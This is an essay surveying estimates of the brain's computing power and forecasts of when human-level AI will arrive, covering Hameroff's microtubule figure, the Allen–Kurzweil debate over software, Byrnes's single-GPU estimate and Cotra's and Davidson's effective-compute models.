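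Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether complicated neurons are worth having by building networks of them, each with a fixed number of parameters to divide between more units and more complex ones. On two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the best networks had units of intermediate complexity. When the number of parameters for the text task quadrupled, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each. Complicated neurons may therefore have been an evolutionary advantage. But the experiment also treats the complexity of units as something that can be traded against their number, and it gives no reason to think that a brain's worth of simple units would fall ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's computing power.

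### Processes that stay inside the cell

A cell can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends. Carlsmith inferred that a process inside a neuron affects how well someone performs a task only if it changes those signals. If so, a model of a neuron that sends the right signals can leave out everything else.

Much of the biology that Dettmers left out passes this test. For example, proteins move receptors to a synapse and strengthen it, which changes what the neuron does later. But many of these processes take minutes or hours. A program that recalculates a neuron's voltage every millisecond would need to update them only occasionally, so including them would add rather little to the total.

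Hameroff accepts that microtubules have to affect a neuron's output. In *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012), he suggested that they alter the threshold at which it fires. The imitation experiments can't show whether he is right, because the simulated neuron had no computing in its microtubules. Testing his idea would require finding living neurons that fire in ways their inputs and membranes can't explain. Carlsmith points out that researchers cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal.

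Hameroff's best evidence that cells compute internally is the paramecium, which swims, finds mates and avoids predators without any synapses. The same example can also be used against his arithmetic. According to the 2001 essay, nearly every cell in the body has about 10^7 tubulins, each able to switch 10^9 times a second. By that count, a paramecium or a liver cell would perform 10^16 operations a second, which is Kurzweil's figure for an entire human brain. The number of switches is evidently a very poor measure of how much useful computing a cell does.

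### What 20 watts allows

Physics sets a limit on computing that applies to cells as well as chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3×10^-21 joules per bit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

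20 ÷ (3×10^-21) = about 7×10^21 bit erasures a second

If each of Hameroff's 10^26 operations erases a bit, the brain needs at least

10^26 × 3×10^-21 = 300,000 watts

or 15,000 times as much power as it has. The figure of 10^27 would require 3 megawatts. Even 10^21 FLOP/s looks doubtful as a description of what the brain literally does, since ordinary arithmetic on two numbers erases several bits and neurons are unlikely to be anywhere near perfectly efficient. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* puts the brain's ceiling lower still, at 6×10^20 bits a second.

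A digital computer may need thousands of steps to reproduce what molecules do in a single event, so simulating the brain could in principle take more operations than the brain performs. Landauer's limit therefore does not restrict the number of operations in a simulation in quite the same way as it restricts the number in the brain.

The limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computation erases none, because it keeps enough to work backwards from each result to the state before it. Such a computation can use as little energy as one likes if it runs slowly enough. Quantum operations are reversible until someone measures the result or the surroundings disturb it. Microtubules could therefore perform 10^26 operations a second on 20 watts if nearly all of them were reversible.

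Hameroff said in the interview that his figure didn't depend on "the quantum business", but without quantum effects he needs another reason to think that the switching is reversible. In his models, a tubulin's next state is determined by its neighbors, and a rule of that kind generally overwrites the old state. If he does rely on quantum effects, he has to show that quantum states can survive in warm, wet tissue.

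### The dispute over decoherence

Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. Engineers usually cool quantum computers close to absolute zero to prevent it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. Orch OR at the time required it to last 25 milliseconds, more than a hundred billion times as long.

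Hameroff recounts the reply that he, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski published. They said Tegmark had tested a model of his own, in which the two versions of an object were 24 nanometers apart, whereas Orch OR needed a separation only about as wide as an atomic nucleus. They also found it odd that heat made superpositions last longer in Tegmark's formula. Their corrected calculation had superpositions lasting 10^-4 seconds, which Hameroff admits was still 250 times too short.

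Hameroff and Penrose later suggested that collapses might happen about ten million times a second, so that a superposition would have to last only 10^-7 seconds. Hameroff considers this "firm ground" because he believes experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan showed coherence lasting 10^-4 seconds. The group measured how well single microtubules conducted electricity on an insulated surface, which does not show that they compute in a living neuron.

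By Penrose's formula, a collapse 250,000 times as fast also needs 250,000 times as much gravitational energy. If that energy grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, each event would involve about 5×10^15 of them. If a thousandth of each neuron's tubulins take part, that means five billion neurons in a single superposition, compared with 20,000 in the original theory. Tegmark's number may well have been too small, but nobody has shown that microtubules do quantum computing in the brain, and the estimate of 10^26 depends on them doing it almost perfectly.

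### Matching a brain without copying it

Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge one has seen is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not that fewer would fail. Every estimate based on the brain's mechanisms has this weakness. For example, the deep network that imitated the rat neuron ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it had learned from.

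Dettmers thought it naive to expect much from this, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain, and brains use so much energy that any waste would have been a disadvantage. But brains are made of cells, which had to grow, repair themselves and fit inside a skull, so even the best brain evolution could produce may not be the most efficient way to do the same tasks on a chip. Dettmers also objected that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms will turn up, and that the only way to prove it is to produce them.

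AI systems now match people at some tasks in mathematics and programming, but no system in 2026 can be using the 10^26 operations a second that Hameroff attributes to the human brain. Even the Colossus 2 data centre is far too slow for that. Companies also run many copies of a system at once, and if ten thousand copies shared all of Colossus 2, each would have about 10^17 operations a second. At Hameroff's speed, one human brain could do all the computing that went into training Grok 4 in about five seconds.

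Machine proofs also bear on Penrose's argument and on Kirkpatrick's similar one, that computers may never reach the logical sophistication of people who prove theorems. Gödel's theorem applies to any machine that follows fixed rules, but it has not prevented machines from proving results that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

The tasks that AI systems still do badly, such as housework, may need more computing. The high estimates also matter more for whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain's structure in enough detail to run it on a computer. An engineer who wants to copy one person's memories and habits has to reproduce whatever in the cells stores them, and can't substitute a method that gets the same test scores with less computing.

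## The view that software is what is missing

Some people think that computers are already fast enough for human-level AI, or soon will be, and that only the right software is missing. They can still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. Paul Allen expected a very long wait, because he thought the software would require a deep scientific understanding of the human mind. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm much like the brain's. Someone could find it next year or in twenty years, and he expects the change that follows to be abrupt.

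### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Their target was Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps, which in short are:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
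3. They won't understand the brain well enough by 2045, because neuroscience has barely begun to explain cognition and is not speeding up exponentially.
4. They won't be able to duplicate a brain by then, because even a good scan does not show how the parts behave.
5. They won't build an equivalent from scratch by then, because AI research is far from doing so and isn't speeding up exponentially either.

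Allen and Greaves defended the fourth step with a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because simulating it also requires knowing how the parts work together.

All three pessimistic steps rest on what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. They keep finding more variation between neurons, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Breakthroughs also come irregularly, and nobody can schedule them. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, as excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, makes "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" a condition for creating the software.

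Allen and Greaves did not put numbers on the brake, but it is easy to see what numbers they would have needed. Suppose each new level of understanding takes k times as much research as the last, and the amount of research grows by a fraction g every year. A new level then arrives about every

ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years

If each level takes twice as much work as the last and research grows by 7% a year, researchers reach a new level about every ten years. The rising difficulty makes progress steady rather than accelerating, but doesn't stop it. The date depends on how many levels remain, which Allen and Greaves did not estimate. AI Impacts similarly objects that knowing progress is slow and has far to go isn't enough to determine whether it will get there by a particular year.

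The psychologist Steven Pinker put it more bluntly in 2008, telling IEEE Spectrum that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. He compared the singularity to the domed cities and jet-pack commuting imagined in his childhood. doc.surf's *technological singularity* lists him and Gordon Moore among the prominent doubters. Pinker was right that a fast computer does nothing interesting without a suitable program, but his remark gives no reason to think the program will take a long time to develop.

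### Vinge's failed dreams

Vinge had worked out in more detail what a failure of software would look like. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness:

effectiveness = k × log2(hardware)

Each doubling of the hardware improves software by the same amount, k. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, software improves by k every eighteen months, and a millionfold improvement in hardware adds only 20k. As with the complexity brake, exponential growth in effort produces only steady progress. The argument also has the same gap, because Vinge didn't say how many k separate today's software from human-level AI. If the answer is twenty, his law puts human-level AI thirty years away, and the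 date still depends on how fast hardware improves.

Vinge thought bad software could stop hardware from improving, which would make things much worse. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) lists weak demand for hardware as a symptom of this kind of failure. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) turns the idea into a scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Projects meant to exploit faster computers fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it. Customers stop wanting faster machines that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then fails, though there may be no physical barrier in sight, and research on new materials stagnates for lack of new computers. People are left with extraordinarily good entertainment and some very large databases, but without the software to make proper use of them.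 In this scenario, the singularity has still not happened by 2040.

In the same talk, Vinge still called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, so he was not predicting this scenario. It is useful because its symptoms are specific enough to check. By 2026 the opposite of the main symptom had occurred, as software developers wanted far more computing than manufacturers could easily supply. The very large databases also turned out to be necessary for the software.

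### Kurzweil's reply: a small design

Kurzweil answered Allen within about a week, complaining in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. In a longer extract, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he explained that he wrote the book partly to answer critics who thought hardware was improving exponentially while software was "stuck in the mud".

Part of the answer concerns how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and in a reply reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil estimated that only 30 to 100 million bytes remain after removing the redundancy. Earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he used a figure of 23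 million bytes and pointed out that Microsoft Word was bigger. Engineers already write programs of that size, so by this reasoning the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated.

Kurzweil estimated that a description of the 100 trillion connections in an adult brain would be a million times as large as the genome. He explained the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and organize themselves as the person encounters the world.

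The biologist PZ Myers had already objected to this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He compared the genome to a seed and argued that the many interactions during development keep adding information, so someone who has only the seed doesn't know what it will grow into. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain and had used it only to set an upper limit on the complexity of the design.

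The limit is less helpful than it looks, because a genome works only inside a cell that reads it, and the length of any program depends on how much the machine running it already does. More importantly, a short program can be extremely hard to find. There are 2^(240,000,000) possible programs of 30 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the one in the genome. Kurzweil's argument shows that intelligence doesn't require trillions of lines of handwritten code, but it doesn't answer Allen and Greaves's objection that people could not understand the design quickly, however short it is.

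### Kurzweil's reply: better algorithms

Kurzweil also argued that software improves quickly, and took his evidence from linear programming. This is a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The example comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, who had it from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Since 82 years is 43 million minutes, the two improvements multiply out correctly:

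1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43 million

But this was a single problem, and apparently one with an unusually large gain. Robert Bixby, who developed one of the leading programs, ran successive versions on a whole set of problems. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that algorithms made the programs 3,300 times as fast on average between 1988 and 2004, less than a tenth of Grötschel's figure. Machines became 1,600 times as fast in the same period. The gain from algorithms was therefore only about twice the gain from hardware over sixteen years, though Bixby called it "far in excess".

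Progress later slowed. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest program from around 2001 on each problem with the fastest available in 2020. It also covered mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to buy. The doubling times below are calculated from its figures and the earlier ones.

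| What the comparison covers | Gain from computers | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time, computers | Doubling time, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planning problem, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Average linear problem, 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 18 months | 16 months |
| Average linear problem, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 4.4 years | 6 years |
| Average mixed-integer problem, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |

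Kurzweil was therefore right that software had not been stuck. In this field, algorithms have roughly kept pace with hardware for over thirty years, a smaller gain than the famous example suggests. The averages leave out some of the most important progress because they can include only problems that the old programs could finish. Koch and colleagues found 149 benchmark problems that none of the old programs could solve in a day. They observed that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is almost always a better algorithm, and faster hardware mostly helps afterward.

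Bixby's history also gives a reason to doubt experts who think their software has stopped improving. By the early 1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the main algorithm, people in the field generally felt that no big gains remained. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new method with a strong theoretical guarantee. It set off a burst of work that improved the old algorithm as well as the new one, and most of the 3,300-fold gain followed.

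None of this answers Allen and Greaves's central point. A linear programming problem can be stated precisely, and anyone can check whether an answer is correct. The researchers knew exactly what their programs had to do and found faster ways of doing it. Nobody could specify as precisely what a program must do to understand a story. The presidential report mentions speech recognition and translation as fields where algorithms had also improved remarkably, but it gives no figures for them because the improvement was as much in quality as in speed. Those fields are much closer to what Allen and Greaves were discussing.

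### Software that nobody wrote

Machine learning offered a way around the problem, because it lets people produce software without knowing how the software will do its job. A developer starts with a large artificial neural network whose parameters are random numbers. The network reads some text and gives a probability for each possible next word. The training program measures the error, and calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts each one slightly:

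new value = old value − step size × (change in error per unit change in the parameter)

After many repetitions over enormous amounts of text, the network predicts well, which requires it to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The developers need to know calculus, statistics and a great deal of engineering, but not how people understand sentences.

Allen and Greaves wrongly assumed that anyone building an intelligent program from scratch would first have to understand cognition, and so would face the same complexity brake as a neuroscientist. Training replaced much of that understanding with computing. They had noted, correctly at the time, that a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and that a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used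 one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, and language models can now easily answer the tightrope question without anyone having programmed in a rule about tightropes.

Some of their critics came close to seeing this in 2011. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can model and simulate things they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning, which has not produced human-level AI, but the general point was correct. Vinge had come closer in his April 2005 talk, where he suggested that programming might become "an exercise in training/teaching" and that hardware might at last be powerful enough for neural networks. He expected such software to waste far more computing than programmers did in 2005, without anyone being able to say exactly where the waste was. He also wondered whether it could be trusted with people's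 lives.

Language models also lend some support to both the genome argument and Myers's objection to it. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a basic one. The trained model is much larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and takes up about 350 billion bytes. A small design can therefore produce a very complicated system, as Kurzweil said. But nearly all the information in that system comes from the text and the long training, much as Myers said that development adds information to what the genome contains.

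For most of the time people had been arguing about software, computers were too slow to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, which took about 3×10^23 FLOP. The CM-5, the fastest supercomputer of 1993, would have needed about 160,000 years at full speed. The fastest of 2011 would have needed about one year. When Allen and Greaves published their article that year, training had only just become a feasible substitute for understanding intelligence, and only for someone willing to devote the world's fastest computer to it.

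Much of Allen and Greaves's argument still holds. Software is still necessary, and a 2026 data center running the AI programs of 1990 would be no better at conversation than those programs were then. Some of the advances that made modern training work were as irregular as Allen and Greaves predicted. For example, nobody in 2011 could have predicted from a trend that Google researchers would publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Allen and Greaves were also right about neuroscience, which is still far from a detailed account of cognition. The complexity brake seems to apply to trained networks too, since researchers can inspect every parameter in a model and still be unable to explain fully why it gave a certain answer.

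To be trained, a program also needs something to learn from, such as a large body of text or a test that can be marked automatically. Where neither exists, people may still have to understand an ability before they can build it. Allen and Greaves's deadline of 2045 has not passed, so their conclusion could in principle be true even though one of their main reasons for it was false.

### A mind on a graphics card

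Byrnes starts from a brain estimate, as Moravec did, and in 2023 he arrived at the same number. He wanted to know how much computing it would take to run an AI that could invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, which is a higher standard than human-level AI in the usual sense. He also assumed that people would already have spent about three years making the method efficient. His calculation counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons:

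10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Byrnes thought it 75% likely that a PC with one RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers, would be enough for human-level AI. The card performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith, whose method Byrnes used, had allowed up to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes considered one enough because the branches of a neuron may be doing little more than simple logic, such as checking whether several inputs arrived together. He also thought 10^14 was a generous upper limit, since engineers would not need to simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes guessed that understanding the brain's algorithm and writing it properly for a chip would reduce the computation needed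 by a factor of about 100, though he admitted he had no justification for the figure.

He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly required a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as fast, though less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example shows how much the computing power needed depends on what one tries to copy, but not which parts of the brain are safe to leave out.

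Moravec expected the software to follow cheap hardware. Byrnes notes that hardware of this speed has been available for years, and concludes that something important is missing, which he thinks is a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. In his view, people are better than AI at figuring out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and they keep what they learn. A language model's parameters are normally fixed once training ends, so it loses whatever it works out in one conversation unless someone saves it as text. Byrnes considers constant learning essential to real human-level AI, and doubts that further training can add it to current models.

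In "Foom & Doom", a pair of essays from 2025, Byrnes argued that language models would not lead to superintelligence but that a different method eventually would. He pointed out that people invented language, science and industry without anyone to imitate. This is a reasonable argument that the brain does something important that text prediction alone does not. But AI's recent mathematical proofs have made it harder to maintain that current methods can't figure out new things. Byrnes can still say that computers can check answers in mathematics but not in most of life. His view now depends more on that difference than it did in 2023.

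### Sparse connections and slow memory

A graphics card may run a brain-like program far more slowly than its advertised speed. Graphics cards reach 10^14 FLOP/s when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. But the brain's connections are sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and most connections are silent at any moment. Critics of the estimate calculated that cards would have to fill the gaps with zeros, which makes 10^15 entries instead of 10^14, and process every entry 100 times a second. That would take 10^17 FLOP/s, or about a thousand cards. Linear programming had the same difficulty. As of 2020, no leading program known to Koch and colleagues used graphics cards, because the cards suit dense calculations and the problems are extremely sparse.

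Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. An RTX 4090 can fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory, so if the program needs a new byte for nearly every operation, running 10^14 operations a second would take about 100 cards. The program would also have to store the connections. One computer engineer calculated that storing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses would take 960 data-center cards, costing about $24 million.

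Byrnes replied that the brain has many more synapses than it has information. He estimated that a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge that a language model also holds, and that this knowledge would fit into about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or a little over 10 billion bytes. A second calculation gives about the same answer, since someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with

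100 × 25 × 3.15×10^7 = 8×10^10 bits

An RTX 4090 could read all of that about 100 times a second. Byrnes later acknowledged that the brain's useful memory might be closer to 100 billion bytes. He didn't think this changed much, but 100 billion bytes is about four times what one card can hold.

Critics, including Jacob Cannell, objected that Byrnes assumed the brain's abilities could be matched with both little storage and little computing. A compact store of knowledge usually takes more computing to use, because answering any question involves most of the stored numbers, while a program using a larger, sparser store can read only the few it needs. The brain might use 10^14 synapses because that saves computing. Byrnes tested this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of a 10^14 FLOP/s cortex works on a thought for 0.3 seconds, it uses 3×10^12 FLOP, about ten times what Byrnes estimated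 GPT-3 needs to process a word and learn from it. So the brain does not seem to do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. The comparison assumes that one thought is equal to one step of GPT-3, which is little more than a guess.

Learning raises a separate difficulty. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher, has suggested counting about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second instead of one, mainly because of the chemical changes through which a synapse learns. That also comes to 10^17 FLOP/s. Since Byrnes insists that a human-level AI must learn all the time, he can't dismiss these changes as irrelevant to such an AI.

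So one card is probably too few, at least for a program that works much like a brain. But an AI company could easily afford a thousand. At the engineer's figure of 960 cards per brain, Colossus 2 could run about 1,500 brains. The objections matter a great deal to whether a hobbyist could run a human-level AI at home, but they give almost no reason to think that hardware is the obstacle to building one.

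### A date that hardware cannot supply

If Byrnes is right, the hardware overhang is already very large. Moravec's formula then cannot predict how much longer human-level AI will take, because the date it gives has passed; supercomputers reached 10^14 operations per second by 2005. A forecaster can conclude only that software has lagged behind hardware for more than twenty years.

The date now depends on when someone has the right idea. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of this each year. The chance that the wait lasts longer than t years is

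0.95^t

There is then about a 10% chance that the idea comes within two years, an even chance that it comes within about 13.5 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 45. After ten years without success, the forecast for the remaining wait is the same as it was at the start. In reality, the yearly chance probably rises as more people look and as cheaper computers let them try more things, but nobody knows by how much.

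The overhang also affects how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once. If the AI needed all of Colossus 2, its inventors could run only one copy until more data centers were built. If it needed 10^14 FLOP/s, the same site could in principle run 15 million copies on the day the software worked, each doing science as well as von Neumann. Each year of delay raises the number of possible copies, because companies keep building data centers for other reasons. In "Foom & Doom" Byrnes guessed that, once the new method did anything impressive, superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

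Training the system also takes time. Byrnes notes that a person becomes a competent engineer in about twenty years, so a machine that learned as efficiently would need 10^14 FLOP/s for twenty years, or 6×10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. One RTX 4090 would need 24 years, while a thousand could finish in nine days if the work can be split efficiently among them. Learning from experience may be hard to split this way, since what someone learns at fifteen depends on what they already knew at fourteen.

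An overhang does not guarantee a sudden change. Chess had an overhang of about ten years, but chess programs still improved gradually because people found better methods a few at a time. Linear programming also improved gradually, even after Karmarkar's breakthrough, which started more than a decade of improvements. Human-level AI would arrive abruptly only if the last missing idea brought most of the ability with it.

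Byrnes expects that it will, because he thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple and does little that looks impressive until it nearly works. Others expect the first version to be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest computers. Byrnes answers that far more people experiment on small machines than on large ones, so a startup or a university group might well get there first. If the first version needed 10,000 times as much computing as the finished one, Colossus 2 could run only 1,500 copies instead of 15 million until the software improved.

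## The view that computing power and better methods multiply

If an early program needs 10,000 times as much computing as a finished one, better software is worth the same as 10,000 times as many chips. Since 2020, forecasters have built their most detailed models of when human-level AI will arrive on exchange rates of this kind. They measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods:

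effective compute = spending on chips × price-performance × training time × algorithmic efficiency

The first three terms give the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency measures how many operations the methods of some base year would have needed to do the work of one operation now. If researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, effective compute grows tenfold, just as it would if their company bought ten times as many chips. On this view, the date of human-level AI depends on when effective compute reaches the amount needed to train it, and there is no general answer to whether hardware or software is holding AI back.

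### From a brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this type in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She had in mind a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including scientific research, which is close to human-level AI as defined here.

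Moravec had gone directly from the brain's speed to a date, but Cotra also accounted for the computation needed for training. Alexander (2022) goes through her calculation in *Biological Anchors*, starting with an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Cotra allowed for artificial networks being ten times less efficient than the brain, so her system needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run. A network requiring that much computation would have roughly 10^15 parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. Judging from smaller networks, it would need about 10^14 training examples.

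The cost of an example depends on how long the system has to work before it finds out how well it did. Cotra called this the horizon. A program predicting the next word learns the answer in about a second, while one running a laboratory might have to wait for weeks. With a horizon of H seconds, the training requirement is:

10^16 FLOP/s × 10^14 examples × H seconds = H × 10^30 FLOP

Nobody knew what H should be, so Cotra used three ranges. The medium range runs from 1,000 seconds (about a quarter of an hour) to a million seconds (about twelve days). Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, which gives 3×10^34 FLOP, a hundred billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

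Three other "anchors" take their numbers from biology. One assumes that training an AI takes as much computing as a person's brain does while they grow up, about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (32 years). Another gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and its horizon is years long because feedback in evolution comes about once a generation. The last adds up the computing done by every nervous system in the history of animal life, at about 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds.

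| Anchor | Training requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% | early 2020s |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3×10^31 | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3×10^37 | 15% | 2056 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

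The dates in the table follow from her main growth assumptions. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and this would double every two and a half years. So would algorithmic efficiency. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. By 2045, price-performance and algorithms would each have doubled ten times, while spending would have stopped at its limit of roughly $440 billion:

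$4.4×10^11 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × 1,000 = 4.4×10^34 FLOP

That is slightly more than the medium horizon requires, so a company could have afforded the training run a little earlier, in 2044.

Cotra's overall forecast was later than this. She gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude instead of using a single midpoint. She also capped the total improvement in algorithms, and the 10% she had set aside pushed the median later still.

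### Shorter horizons and machine researchers

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forward to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050.

The biggest change was that Cotra had come to think the AI would only need to automate most machine-learning research, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need one year. She also gave more weight to short horizons, because programming gives quick feedback and there is a lot of code to learn from.

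She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raised her figure almost tenfold. At her growth rates, that difference equals about two and a half years of progress while spending is still doubling, and nearly four years after it stops. A higher measured rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important correction, but it was not among her main reasons for the revision.

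Cotra had treated growth in price-performance and algorithms as fixed trends. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023), also at Open Philanthropy, describes a model in which both depend on how much research goes into them. At each step of the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of human tasks AI can do. AI then does that share of the research on chips and algorithms, and the improvements raise effective compute at the next step. Investors also spend more once they see that AI is useful.

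In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the model's starting rate, that increase would take ten years. Davidson's median was about three years, because money and machine researchers speed up the growth. Including these effects moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year of reaching human level.

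The feedback had barely begun when both dates started to look too late, so it can't be the reason AI reached its present abilities earlier than predicted.

### Almost eleven times a year

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, looked for the error using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox drew on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. He estimated that each year, physical computing for the largest training runs was growing about 3.6-fold and algorithms were becoming about 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year.

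Her forecast for hardware was very good. In her model, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4×10^26 FLOP, about four-fifths of what it took to train Grok 4, which came out that July. Its accuracy was partly luck, because her starting prices were almost ten times too high, but few AI forecasts from 2020 have done as well. Alexander notes that neither she nor Davidson allowed for companies training their models for longer.

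The algorithmic estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computing later programs needed to match AlexNet, which won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. To do this, they retrained openly available designs and stopped each when it reached AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. The computing required had therefore halved about every sixteen months over seven years, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

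Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, and large groups of researchers had worked directly on raising that score. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, which might also require separate progress in vision, language and movement. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields. She settled on a halving time of about two and a half years, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

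Her caution was reasonable, but the error was in the opposite direction. Alexander attributes this to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, with most of the possible savings already made. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and companies building the best AI systems are working on hard ones.

Small differences in a yearly rate become enormous over a decade. Ten years of growth at Cotra's rate makes algorithms 16 times as efficient, while ten years at 3.0-fold makes them 59,000 times as efficient. If everything else in her model stays the same, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in:

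- 2044 with her rate
- 2039 with the rate Hernandez and Brown measured
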